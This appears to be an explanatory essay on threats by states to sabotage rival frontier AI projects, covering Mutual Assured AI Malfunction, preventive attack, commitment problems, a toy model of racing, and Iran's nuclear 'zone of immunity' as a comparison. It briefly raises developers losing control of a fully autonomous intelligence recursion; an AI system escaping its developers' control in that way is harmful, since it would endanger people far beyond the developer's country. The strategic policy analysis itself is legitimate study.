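# Racing to Invulnerability Under the Threat of AI Sabotage

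## Threats to sabotage AI projects and the replies open to the target

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of important tasks. Some aim for superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Governments watch this work because they expect it to affect military and economic power. Since 2025, several American strategists have argued that a state might sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival about to succeed. The threatened state can give way, negotiate, protect itself, threaten something back, or try to finish before the attack comes.

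### What a frontier project consists of, and why a rival might fear it

A frontier AI project, one that works at the limit of current capability, depends mostly on computing equipment. Developers train a model by running large numbers of specialised chips together in data centres. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that OpenAI needed about 25,000 graphics processors to train GPT-4, and that experts estimate a single frontier model could take millions of chips by 2030. The American developer Anthropic (2026), in *2028*, a policy paper on competition with China, names access to these chips as the most important ingredient of AI development. The data centres also need electricity on an industrial scale. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Projects also need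 elite engineers and data scientists, whose number a Hoover Institution working paper (2026) puts in the hundreds.

A rival might care so much partly because it believes that the first state to reach AGI wins for good. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this idea, under the name "decisive strategic advantage", became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give the fullest statement of the fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They worry about an AI that finds hidden nuclear submarines, or designs a missile defence that stops a rival from striking back. A state with such a "strategic monopoly" could do as it liked with the others.

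Hendrycks and colleagues think the fastest route to that position is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems research and build their successors with full autonomy. If a developer ran 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and this sped up progress even tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They also think that a developer who starts a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards will probably lose control of it, and that the damage would spread beyond the developer's country. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.

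James Fearon, a political scientist, disputes the first of these fears in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection commissioned by the research organisation RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. He expects that AGI will not give any state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. Nobody could then safely invade a nuclear-armed country that had lost the AI race. If he is right, the winner would gain much less than the strategists suppose. But Karl Mueller observes in the same collection that a decision to attack depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and those beliefs may be false.

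### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang drew a theory of deterrence from these fears. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals meet any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rival that built a superintelligence and controlled it would threaten the survival of every other state.
2. A rival that built one and lost control of it would threaten their survival too.
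3. States will not accept either outcome, and will act to disable a project that seems headed for one of them.
4. They have the means, because spying on an AI project and sabotaging it are relatively easy, while shielding one is slow and ruinously expensive.
5. The leading states understand all this about one another.

A state that bids for a monopoly must then expect some rival to disable its project before it nears completion, so it has little reason to bid. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as the default condition, which requires no treaty, and they think the AI superpowers are already in it.

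The third premise is a forecast about governments, and the historical support is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The argument also depends on the saboteur acting in time, and a project that thinks it can finish first may respond to the threat by hurrying.

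Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the actions MAIM covers as a ladder, with espionage at the bottom. Next is covert sabotage, which degrades a project without revealing that anyone has interfered. Above that they place open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, followed by physical strikes on the same targets, which they think are probably unnecessary. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

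Hendrycks and colleagues think states must work to keep the standoff stable. They want each side to explain in advance how it would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war, and they want states to improve their means of cyberattack so that they have less need for missiles. They would have developers build large data centres far from cities, and states keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue regimes, whom threats of sabotage may not deter. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that merely runs consumer services, and they speculate that AI systems could one day carry out the inspections and report only a verdict, without exposing secrets. They also propose an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile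 defences. They warn that even a rumour of fortification could convince a rival that a dangerous bid was under way. Peace under this scheme depends on each project staying vulnerable, so a developer who protects its project weakens the arrangement.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, doubt that the balance would hold. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they point out that security at the main projects would have to be good enough to keep non-state actors from stealing the technology but poor enough for rival states to see what is going on and interfere. No one has much reason to keep security within that narrow range. Frontier training currently needs thousands of advanced chips, which makes projects visible, but Barnett and Scher think this could change. Under mutual threats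 of sabotage, they rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, which is lower than in a race by a single national project.

### Preventive attack, denial and punishment

The debate over AI sabotage borrows the terms "preventive" and "preemptive" from the study of war, and journalists and officials often confuse them. Mueller defines preventive attacks as the use of armed force, or related means such as cyberattack, to weaken an adversary before a potential conflict or to remove a threat altogether. In a preemptive attack, the attacker expects to be attacked soon and wants to strike first. A preemptive war may be lawful, but a preventive one usually is not. Sabotage that aims to keep a rival from ever reaching AGI is preventive.

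Deterrence also comes in two forms. A state deters by denial when it makes an attack look unlikely to succeed, and by punishment when it makes the consequences look too severe even if the attack would succeed. Mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff that MAIM is named after, relies on punishment, since neither side can stop the other's missiles but each can destroy the other in return. MAIM works mainly by denial. The would-be monopolist holds back because it expects to lose the project rather than its cities, and only the top rung of the ladder threatens punishment in the ordinary sense. The target may also try to deter the saboteur by either method.

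### How openly people discuss sabotage in 2026

*Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers how the United States and China might act if AGI were imminent or already existed. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, does not forecast when AGI will arrive. He follows the two countries' choices through four phases: both pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. He recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and he thinks AGI might never become the guiding aim in China that it is in Silicon Valley.

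Press coverage focused on the military options. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), published by Futurism, quotes Stokes on a "laggard state" that might try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation because, as *Съветник на Обама* on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reports his reasoning, states have come to treat them, to some degree, as normal practice short of war. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him describing missiles and bombs as "the final option", and he adds that they carry the greatest risk of escalation. Stokes recommends rehearsing a decision, not bombing as the headlines suggest. Still, a former White House official has now listed strikes on a nuclear power's data centres as an option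 and asked the government to study when it might intervene.

Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, replied that talk of force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". Its editors noted that both countries have nuclear weapons and wrote that China would not let "this fantasy succeed". They did not specify what act would trigger a reprisal or what form it would take. They also called the proposed attack a "preemptive strike", though a strike on a country that is only developing AGI would be preventive. The editorial is not government policy, but it suggests how such proposals sound in Beijing.

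As of early October 2026, no public evidence shows that any state has attacked a rival's frontier AI project to stop it. Dir.bg reports Stokes as saying that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have not yet crossed. Iran hit Amazon data centres with missiles this year, and TechRadar reports that American military capabilities went offline as a result, but the strikes were part of an existing conflict and Iran was not trying to halt a rival's bid for AGI. Covert sabotage is harder to rule out. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often turn out unpredictably even without interference, so a developer might mistake an attack for bad luck, and a victim that detected one might keep quiet.

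### What the target can do

The simplest reply is to stop the project. This removes the rival's motive for sabotage only if the rival believes the project has stopped, and convincing it is difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A government that stops also gives up whatever it hoped to gain from the technology, and it may see that as a large sacrifice to escape a threat that nobody has yet carried out.

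Bargaining would let the work continue on agreed terms. The threat itself can prompt negotiations, since, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, a state able to sabotage a project can demand inspections in return for leaving it alone. Both sides have shown some interest in talks. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has urged China and the United States to discuss AI safety in high-level meetings because some of the risks cross borders. CNAS reports that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. These steps are still far from an agreement on who may build what.

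The remaining replies fit Mueller's three ways of averting a preventive attack: denying the attacker success ("protect and preempt"), punishing the attacker ("threaten and respond") and reassuring it ("reassure and reward"). Reassurance tries to make the status quo look better than an attack, and may include joint development, exchange of technology or openness about a project's purpose. It could even mean deliberately leaving one's data centres exposed, as Hendrycks and colleagues would like. Mueller is cautious about how much reassurance can achieve, because reputations change slowly, foreign governments give more weight to actions than to words, and a state can withdraw its promises later.

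Hiding and hardening are both forms of denial. A state can conceal where the work happens or mislead a rival about it. It can also harden the project with armour, depth, dispersal, redundancy or computer security. Mueller sees two connected drawbacks. Most of the expense and delay comes at the start, and an AI program has so many points of attack that a defence with gaps may be worth little, because the attacker will target the gaps. He adds that even good defences deter poorly when an attack takes few resources and carries almost no risk, since the attacker may then try despite a small chance of success. Mueller also counts as denial a strike on the rival's means of attack before it can use them, but this makes the target a preventive attacker itself and could start a war.

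A state that cannot protect everything may prefer to threaten retaliation. The United States and China already have the forces to retaliate, and Mueller thinks these do much to discourage large-scale bombing. The threat is weaker against smaller attacks because the victim may not know who attacked. A precise red line makes a threat more credible, but it also lets the rival know how close it can safely come. Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it might gladly sacrifice its own AI program to be rid of the leader's.

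These replies can conflict. A government cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also offer them as hostages, and openness that reassures a rival will also show it what to attack. The government may also misread the threat. Mueller thinks that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then make better use of the technology itself, in which case Beijing would gain from espionage but not from sabotage. An American project that prepared for sabotage would then be paying for protection it did not need.

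In a race to invulnerability, a state that expects sabotage tries to finish its AI project before the attack comes. It aims either to gain a capability that protects the project or to present the rival with a fait accompli, a completed change that the rival must accept or make greater sacrifices to reverse. The state is invulnerable to a given attacker once that attacker can no longer stop or undo the project without losses it is unwilling to accept. Mueller's scheme has no separate category for racing. It is closest to denial, because it tries to leave no time in which an attack could work. But unlike hardening, which can protect a slow project, racing helps only if the project finishes and then gains protection, either from defences or from something the AI itself makes possible.

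## When a threat speeds a project up instead of stopping it

A government that hears a sabotage threat and decides to race accepts, more or less, four premises:

1. Finishing the project brings protection.
2. The attack is neither certain nor immediate, so the project has some chance of finishing first.
3. Stopping costs about as much as an attack would.
4. The rival cannot credibly promise to spare a project that stops, or to stop its own.

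The first two conditions make the race worth winning and possible to win, and the other two make stopping unattractive. None has to be wholly true, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A government that would lose fairly little by stopping may still race if it thinks an attack is unlikely.

### Does finishing bring protection?

In his 2026 RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr uses the first premise as an objection to MAIM. He thinks threats of attack probably won't deter AI progress, because a side that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes can then prevent the strike, "basically creating a veto power on the other's MAIM strategy". If he is right, the threat works only until the target reaches superintelligence, and a target that knows this has a reason to hurry.

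Mazarr does not describe how the veto would work, but some of MAIM's own defenders give a reason to believe in it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rivals will act because a sole owner of superintelligence could build new weapons. Those weapons would presumably also keep rivals away, which gives the target an equally good reason to finish quickly.

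But a finished AI system is only a set of weights on some computers, and turning it into protection against sabotage takes longer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects delays between an AGI's ideas and their military use, because somebody has to do the engineering, set up production and learn to use the results. Mueller, in the same collection, assumes that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. A project therefore has to keep racing until its protection is in place, and its rival may be most alarmed in the months just before that.

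Mazarr's forecast is also hard to reconcile with his veto. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, with some fields years behind others, so that no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. Without such a moment, it is hard to see when the veto would begin. The two claims are consistent if the veto is conditional, meaning that a racer could escape the threat of sabotage if superintelligence arrived as suddenly as MAIM's proponents suppose. That is a serious problem for MAIM, but it gives a government a reason to race only if the government also expects a sudden breakthrough.

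Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues for speed for a different reason. She thinks the danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states may misjudge what their rivals can do, and that a faster race could shorten it. But she has a transparent race in mind, and a project that expects sabotage has strong reason to hide its progress.

### Will the attack come in time?

Mazarr gives several reasons to doubt that it will. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. He also sees no obvious threshold at which to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on the intelligence problem, arguing that MAIM depends on states watching one another's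 progress, which is harder than its inventors admit.

An attack also depends on a series of judgements by the rival's government. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oscar Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into steps. He gives about a 70 percent chance to the first, that China will come to take the prospect of American superintelligence seriously enough. China must then still decide to act, and the action must work.

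Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals already have the means to sabotage an AI project. Data centres are hard to bury because they are large and give off a lot of heat, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They also say that most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave a rival plenty of time to act. These points suggest that an attack could succeed, but they are weaker evidence of when one would come. The escalation ladder works against a quick attack, because each rung gives the target notice.

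The target must also decide whether to believe the threat. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that leaders know more about their own willingness to fight than their opponents do, and have an incentive to exaggerate it. He shows that if a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the other side will generally do the same thing whatever it hears, because a state that would never fight has just as much reason to issue the warning. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia was not bluffing, but the German secretary of state, Jagow, had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

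Costly signals are more convincing. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and making commitments that would embarrass a leader at home if they proved false. In the AI case, a small act of sabotage might be such a signal, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that early escalations can act as a message when other communication has failed. A government could therefore start racing because it thinks the threat is a bluff, and learn from the first malfunction that the threat was real.

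### What a project loses by stopping

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr put forward the third premise in a March 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They argued that even a credible threat might not deter a rival from pursuing superintelligence, because halting "would entail essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote.

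A state that stops its project won't get superintelligence, while a state that carries on will get it unless sabotage succeeds. Carrying on is therefore never worse than stopping, and it is better if the sabotage fails. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, one of which is that the threatened harm must exceed what the target stands to gain. A threat merely to take the project away will rarely meet that condition, because the target would also give up the project by complying.

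The premise is weakest at the word "essentially". A state that stops keeps its chips, its engineers and any income from its existing AI products, and it can start again later. If a saboteur quietly spoils a training run, the victim loses little more than that run and may well try again, so the premise is roughly true for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. It is false for the upper rungs, because a missile strike would destroy equipment worth billions of dollars, probably kill people, and might begin a war.

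Wildeford and Delaney's critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, sets out the assumptions that MAIM needs at this point. China must prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States must prefer conceding some AI development to a war with China. If Washington has that preference, threats at the top of the escalation ladder can work. But the state making those threats would have to fight the war too, and the target will notice this. If a rival carries out only the attacks it would readily make, the target loses little beyond the project. The target is most likely to doubt threats of attacks that would take away much more.

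Better defences would worsen this problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for cooperation and sees some merit in MAIM, says that if projects could resist cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A strike would be less likely than before, but much more damaging to the target.

### Why the rival's promise carries little weight

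A government might accept the loss of its project if it could be sure of getting something in return, such as a matching halt on the other side. Whether it can be sure is a version of the old question of why rational states fight. Fearon observes that because war destroys things, under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose one state has a 60 percent chance of winning a disputed province and fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. War is then worth 48 percent of the province to the first state and 32 percent to the second, so any division that gives the first between 48 and 68 percent leaves both better off.

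Fearon finds two main answers, the private information described above and the commitment problem. In a commitment problem, states may agree on what a good bargain would be, yet be unable to trust each other to keep it because no higher authority will enforce it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the kinds of commitment problem Fearon described, including preventive war, share a common mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

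In a made-up example, two states are dividing something worth 100 this year and 100 next year. The stronger one has an 80 percent chance of winning a war this year and keeping everything from then on, but the fighting would destroy a tenth of the value. War now is therefore worth 0.8 × 180 = 144 to it. If it waits, its chance of winning drops to 20 percent, and a war next year would be worth only 0.2 × 90 = 18. The weaker state would rather hand over 150 of the 200 than fight now, because it would keep 50 and can expect only 36 from war. But it can hand over at most 100 this year. It would owe the other 50 next year, when it will be the stronger side and have no reason to hand over more than 18. The state that is strong today can therefore count on at most 118 from peace, which is less than the 144 it expects from war, so it attacks. If its chance of winning dropped only to 60 percent, it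 could count on 154 and would keep the peace.

A state close to superintelligence is like the rising state in this example. Even if it sincerely promises to be gentle afterwards, its rival cannot rely on that, so the rival threatens sabotage now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to advanced AI and treats the commitment problem as more important.

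The fourth premise reverses the problem. If the leading state stops and its rival promises to stop but secretly continues, the rival catches up and then pulls ahead, and the former leader can no longer hold it to its promise. The rival has become what Powell calls the "once-weak bargainer", who is certain to want to renege if the shift in power is large and fast enough. This can happen even if neither government is dishonest. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a risky war, but know that it would be worthless once one of them is dominant.

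The premise assumes that a rival can credibly promise both to spare a project that has stopped and to stop its own. The first promise is fairly believable, since attacking a stopped project would have some downside for the rival and little benefit. The promise to stop is much harder to believe, because breaking it could bring the rival an enormous gain.

There are ways to avoid this problem. Inspections would let each side see a violation before it changed the balance. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge formally not to attack each other's AI progress, though he concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit not to abuse a decisive advantage if it gained one. That looks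 hard when adversaries are confident that the United States will gain the advantage and would abuse it. When they are uncertain, which the paper considers more realistic, gestures of restraint may be enough to keep them from attacking.

States might also stop without trusting each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and works out the cost thresholds at which each combination of choices is in their interest. If both governments think that superintelligence itself is dangerous enough, neither gains by racing while the other pauses, so neither needs the other's promise to stop. The fourth premise applies only where a state expects to gain by breaking its word.

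### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an original illustration. None of the authors mentioned above proposed it, and its numbers come from no measurement.

A government can stop its project, which is worth 0. If it races and finishes, it gains V. If a disabling attack comes first, it loses L, which stands for the harm an attack does beyond the loss of the project itself. The attack hazard λ is the chance per month that the attack arrives, given that none has come yet, and the project needs T more months before it is protected. When the hazard stays constant, the chance of finishing in time is

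p = e^(−λT)

and a race is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average. This is greater than 0 when

p > L/(V + L).

Let L be half of V, so that an attack hurts half as much as success helps. The government should then race if its chance of finishing is better than one in three. With 12 months to go, the results look like this:

| Hazard per month (λ) | Chance of finishing (p) | Value of racing | Value of saving one month |
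|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.68V | 0.024V |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.32V | 0.041V |
| 0.083 | 0.37 | 0.05V | 0.046V |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.05V | 0.045V |

Stopping becomes the better choice when the hazard λ rises above 0.092, where the attack would come before the project finishes about two times in three. If the project can cut its remaining time from 12 months to 8, the limit rises to 0.137. At a hazard of 0.10, a government should give up a 12-month project but continue an 8-month one, so the threat gives the project a reason to shorten its schedule.

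The last column of the table gives the approximate gain from finishing one month sooner, which is λp(V + L). The gain is small when the threat is weak, because an attack is unlikely, and when the threat is very strong, because the attack will probably come first either way. It peaks at λ = 1/T, where the average wait for an attack equals the time the project still needs. Here that is 0.083, just below the level that would make the government stop. Moderate threats therefore create the most urgency, and a rival who gradually raises the threat will speed the project up before stopping it. If L is greater than about 0.58V, the stopping point comes before the peak, and the urgency grows until the government gives up.

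If the third premise holds and an attack would leave the government no worse off than stopping, L is 0 and the government should race however strong the threat is. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of this conclusion. If L is twice V, for example because the attack would start a war, a hazard of 0.034 is enough to stop a 12-month project. The hazard tends to be lower when L is large, because the rival will hesitate to carry out such a threat.

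The first premise matters as much. Suppose finishing brings protection only half the time, and the attack succeeds when there is no protection. If L is again half of V, the government needs a better than two-in-three chance of finishing, and its limit drops from 0.092 to 0.034. A government that takes Fearon's delays seriously should therefore be much easier to deter than one that expects a veto on the day training ends.

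The model leaves out two important effects. Finishing a month sooner usually means giving up some safety, and the rival may become more likely to attack when it sees the project speed up.

### Threats tied to a particular method

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the argument that a state loses as much by halting as by being attacked. They accept, for the sake of argument, that some state might pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences, but say that the threat can still influence how it does so. If a rival threatens sabotage specifically against an intelligence recursion, the racer has a reason to choose a less risky method. The racer would also have to divert money and effort from research to hardening. And if it hardened its project while refusing to negotiate, other states would know it was set on building superintelligence.

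The model supports the first of these points. Suppose the project can reach the same goal in 8 months by a recursion, or in 18 months with people still directing the research, and let L again be half of V. If the rival threatens both routes equally, with a hazard of 0.05 a month, the recursion is worth 0.51V and the slower route 0.11V, so the threat pushes the project towards the method the rival fears most. If the rival instead concentrates on the recursion, so that the hazard is 0.10 there and 0.02 on the slower route, the values become 0.17V and 0.55V. The project should then take the slower route, although the rival has not stopped it.

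This works only if the rival can tell from outside which method a project is using, which is the observation problem again. The racer must also believe that the rival will leave the slower route alone, but that depends on another promise about future behaviour and so runs into the fourth premise. Abecassis also objects that a recursion could take only days or weeks. If it took two weeks, a rival with an even chance of striking in any given month would fail to strike before it finished about 70 percent of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that inspections could then support an earlier red line with a wider margin. That seems right, but an earlier line forbids more ordinary research and leaves less of a slower route open.

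The effect of hardening is also less certain than they suggest. Hardening delays the project, which raises T, but it should also reduce the hazard, λ. If it halves λ and less than doubles T, the racer is better off.

### Following instead of leading

A state may prefer to follow its rival, as Mueller thinks China might, although the argument so far has assumed that finishing first is worthwhile. He adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI that a private company had built. A state that is ahead but under threat could likewise slow down, let its rival take the expensive and conspicuous steps, and copy the results.

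Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, partly support this. They expect the major powers to reach each AI milestone at nearly the same time, and think the size and duration of any lead would be uncertain. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models have competed well with Western ones on important tests despite export controls. Mazarr writes that, by most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply a related idea to the United States. They blame the all-out race on the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, and recommend that the country invest in an AI industry resilient enough to ride out the transition.

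In the model, a project that stops racing can still gain something by coming second. If second place is worth F, the condition for racing becomes p > (F + L)/(V + L). When F is a quarter of V, with L and T as before, a 12-month project should stop at a monthly hazard of 0.058 instead of 0.092.

If a government believes the first state to reach AGI wins permanently, it will set F below zero, because stopping means living under the winner. If F is minus a quarter of V, the government should keep racing at any hazard up to 0.149. Once second place looks as bad as an attack, no threat will stop it. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose government entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation because the alternative looked worse.

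## What makes a project immune to attack

A government that races expects its project to become invulnerable, but invulnerability depends on the attacker and on the consequences that attacker would accept. A bunker that withstands one air force may not withstand another, and a rival that would never bomb a project may be willing to sabotage it in secret.

Let d be the number of months by which the attacker's best attack would set the project back, v the value it puts on each month of delay, and c everything the attack would cost it, including retaliation. The project is invulnerable to that attacker when

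vd < c

The attacker's gain is measured in delay because an attack rarely ends a large program for good. When Christiane Amanpour asked Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, whether a strike could end Iran's nuclear program, he answered that there were "no perfect solutions" (CNN, *Interview with Ehud Barak*, 2012). All three quantities differ between attackers and change over time. A bigger bomb raises d, better missile defences lower the attacker's c, and a change of government can suddenly change v. A project that meets the condition may still be attacked, since the attacker relies on its own estimates and may want something besides delay.

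### Five ways to become invulnerable

A project can protect its sites, spread its work over several places, hide, keep the power to retaliate, or preserve knowledge and copies that would survive a strike. The power to retaliate raises c, while the other four mainly reduce d. Most of the evidence comes from Iran, which has tried all five. Its nuclear program depends on centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors use uranium with less than 5 percent of this isotope, and weapons use about 90 percent.

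To protect a site, its owner must put enough rock or concrete above the equipment that the attacker's best weapon cannot reach it. The equipment must also work underground, and the owner has to guess what weapons the attacker will have years later. *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (Eisenstadt, 2025) reports that Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz lies about 25 feet down, Fordow lies 250 to 300 feet down, and newer works near Natanz are deeper still. An attacker who cannot reach a hall may still be able to block its entrances, and a shock that leaves the roof standing can wreck delicate machines.

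A project spread across many sites has no single target that an attacker can destroy to stop it. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and one raid was enough each time because each program depended on one reactor to make plutonium. Eisenstadt estimates that replacing such a reactor, or switching to enrichment, could take at least five to seven years. Iran has more than half a dozen main sites, and a small secret plant might need only a few hundred advanced centrifuges, so he thought Iran could regain a significant capability within a year or two of a strike.

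Dispersing a project helps only if its sites can replace one another. If each site does a different necessary job, losing any of them stops the work. In 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Israel*, Iran's conversion plant, which turned uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, was above ground at Isfahan. After the strikes of June 2025, as CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* recounts, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Vice President JD Vance argued that destroying the conversion and enrichment plants had closed Iran's path to a weapon, regardless of what had happened to its uranium. Dispersal also gives less protection against an attacker who can strike many times.

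Concealment keeps an attacker from knowing what to strike. It works only if foreign spies, satellites and inspectors all miss the site, and the owner may not know when it has failed. Fordow was secret until President Obama disclosed it in September 2009. Iran has since had more success at Isfahan. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, about a new enrichment plant there on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing the next day, before inspectors could visit. The agency still did not know the plant's exact location in 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog increasingly concerned about Iran enrichment plant, report says* (2026). Dawn's *IAEA does not know status of new Iranian enrichment facility in Isfahan* reports that Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, told reporters the plant might be "simply an empty hall". This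 uncertainty makes an attack harder to plan, but it may also lead an attacker to assume the worst.

The power to retaliate can deter an attack on a project, but it doesn't make the project harder to damage. The project's government needs forces that would survive the first strike, a target the attacker cares about, and the will to accept the consequences. Iran relied partly on the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, whose missiles Eisenstadt describes as an arsenal for responding to such an attack. Most of that arsenal was gone by early 2025, and an Israeli air raid in October 2024 had cut Iran's ability to make missiles. Iran was then more open to attack than it had been for years, even though the rock above its nuclear site at Fordow was intact. Eisenstadt also points out that Iran would want to hurt its attackers enough to prevent a second strike without provoking a larger war. That limit makes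 its threat less frightening to a stronger state.

Surviving knowledge shortens the time a program needs to recover. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's nuclear scientists kept their knowledge and much of their infrastructure. Eisenstadt credits United Nations inspectors and the 2003 invasion with ending the program. Knowledge can fail to save a program if the government falls, if the experts cannot get equipment, or if an attacker kills the people who hold it. Israel killed at least six senior nuclear scientists on the first day of its 2025 campaign against Iran. A stock of enriched uranium is more useful than knowledge alone because it preserves years of finished work, but an attacker can look for it. An AI model's weights would be much easier to copy.

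### Barak's zone of immunity

Barak gave the idea its best-known name, the "zone of immunity". In November 2011 he told CNN that Iran was entering this zone by adding redundancy to its program and spreading the work over many more sites with more hidden elements. In "probably three quarters" of a year, he said, nobody would be able to do anything practical about the program, as The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb* reports. According to a Washington Institute analysis, no Israeli official had previously made clear that technical capacity might limit a strike.

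Depth became more prominent a few months later, after Iran began operating Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom that was to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. Katz, in *Barak*, a Jerusalem Post report from February 2012, puts the plant close to 100 metres down, somewhat deeper than Eisenstadt's figure. Barak warned that Iran's program would soon be too heavily fortified for a strike to succeed.

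Barak's fullest explanation concerned Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Barak said Khamenei had not ordered a weapon because he believed that foreign spies would learn of the order and that an attack might follow. According to Barak, Khamenei preferred to build up his protection first, through redundancy, more uranium at low and medium enrichment, more centrifuges, more sites and better defences.

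On this account, Iran reversed the order of a race by seeking protection first and leaving the step its rivals feared for a time of its choosing. In *Would We Know if Iran Decides to Build a Bomb?*, Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that Barak's logic would remove an identifiable red line, the order to build a bomb, which spies can watch for. The United States would then face the harder decision of whether to attack a capability that might one day lead to a weapon.

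Barak acknowledged to TIME (2012) that the zone of immunity had no clear boundary. He called immunity "a process" in which Israel's chance of causing a significant delay shrank every quarter.

### Withstanding an attack and finishing before one

Later in 2012, Shashank Joshi questioned the term in *What is the zone of immunity?*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. An early account had placed Iran in the zone once an attack could no longer "derail" its program. Joshi replied that if derailing meant ending the program, Iran was already immune, since the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had said that an Israeli attack would delay it but probably not destroy it. If derailing meant delaying the program, he argued, the definition needed a minimum length of delay.

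Joshi also asked why Iran should become more immune each month. He found almost no evidence that Iran was strengthening Fordow, but the program had grown. Iran had doubled its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent since February, to 189.4 kilograms, and had doubled the number of centrifuges installed at Fordow since May, to 2,140. He considered two ways this growth might bring immunity.

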